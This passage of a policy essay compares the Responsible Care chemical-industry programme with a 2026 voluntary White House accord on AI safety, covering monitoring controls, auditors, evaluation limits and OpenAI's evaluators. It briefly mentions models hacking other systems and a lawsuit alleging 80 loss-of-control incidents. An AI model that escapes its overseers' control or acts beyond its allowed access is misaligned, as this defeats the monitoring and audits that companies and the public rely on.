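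Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed American chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that factories had to report to the government. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was, then compared each factory's emissions with those expected for its size and industry. Members improved more slowly than non-members.

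One likely reason is that outsiders could see who had signed but not who was keeping the promise. A careless company could then improve its reputation as much as a careful one, at much lower cost. The study can't prove that membership made companies worse, because those that joined may have differed in other ways, and non-members may have copied the codes without joining. But in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger used different methods to deal with such differences and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%.

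The same two economists found that Responsible Care reduced industrial accidents by about 69%. By the end of the period they studied, the association had begun to require outside certification, which may have helped. Companies also have selfish reasons to prevent accidents, because an explosion can destroy their own plant and injure their own staff, whereas neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution. Responsible Care seems to have worked better where members' carelessness would have hurt the members themselves.

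### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Meta and xAI have often been slow to adopt safety practices. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign.

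The accord asks each company for four layers of protection:

- controls that monitor models for dangerous abilities and stop them hacking other systems unintentionally
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, the measures are partly meant to give customers and the public more confidence in AI, so the accord appeals to a market motive.

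The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. Governments might later write its measures into law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model, so each company can choose its own auditor and tests. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". A company that falsely told customers it had an independent auditor might face a case for deception, but one that hired an undemanding auditor probably wouldn't.

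Even strict auditors have limited tools. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to know whether test results apply outside the test setting (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

When OpenAI announced its four evaluators in November, it said the work supported its commitments under the accord, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. California had sued the company that week, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI's stated reason and the timing both suggest that governments influenced the programme, although Altman had made his promise before both the accord and the lawsuit. Zvi noticed that the announcement didn't mention that promise. The accord calls only for an outside auditor and doesn't specify a level of access, so OpenAI could plausibly satisfy it without giving anyone the employee-like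 access that Altman had offered.
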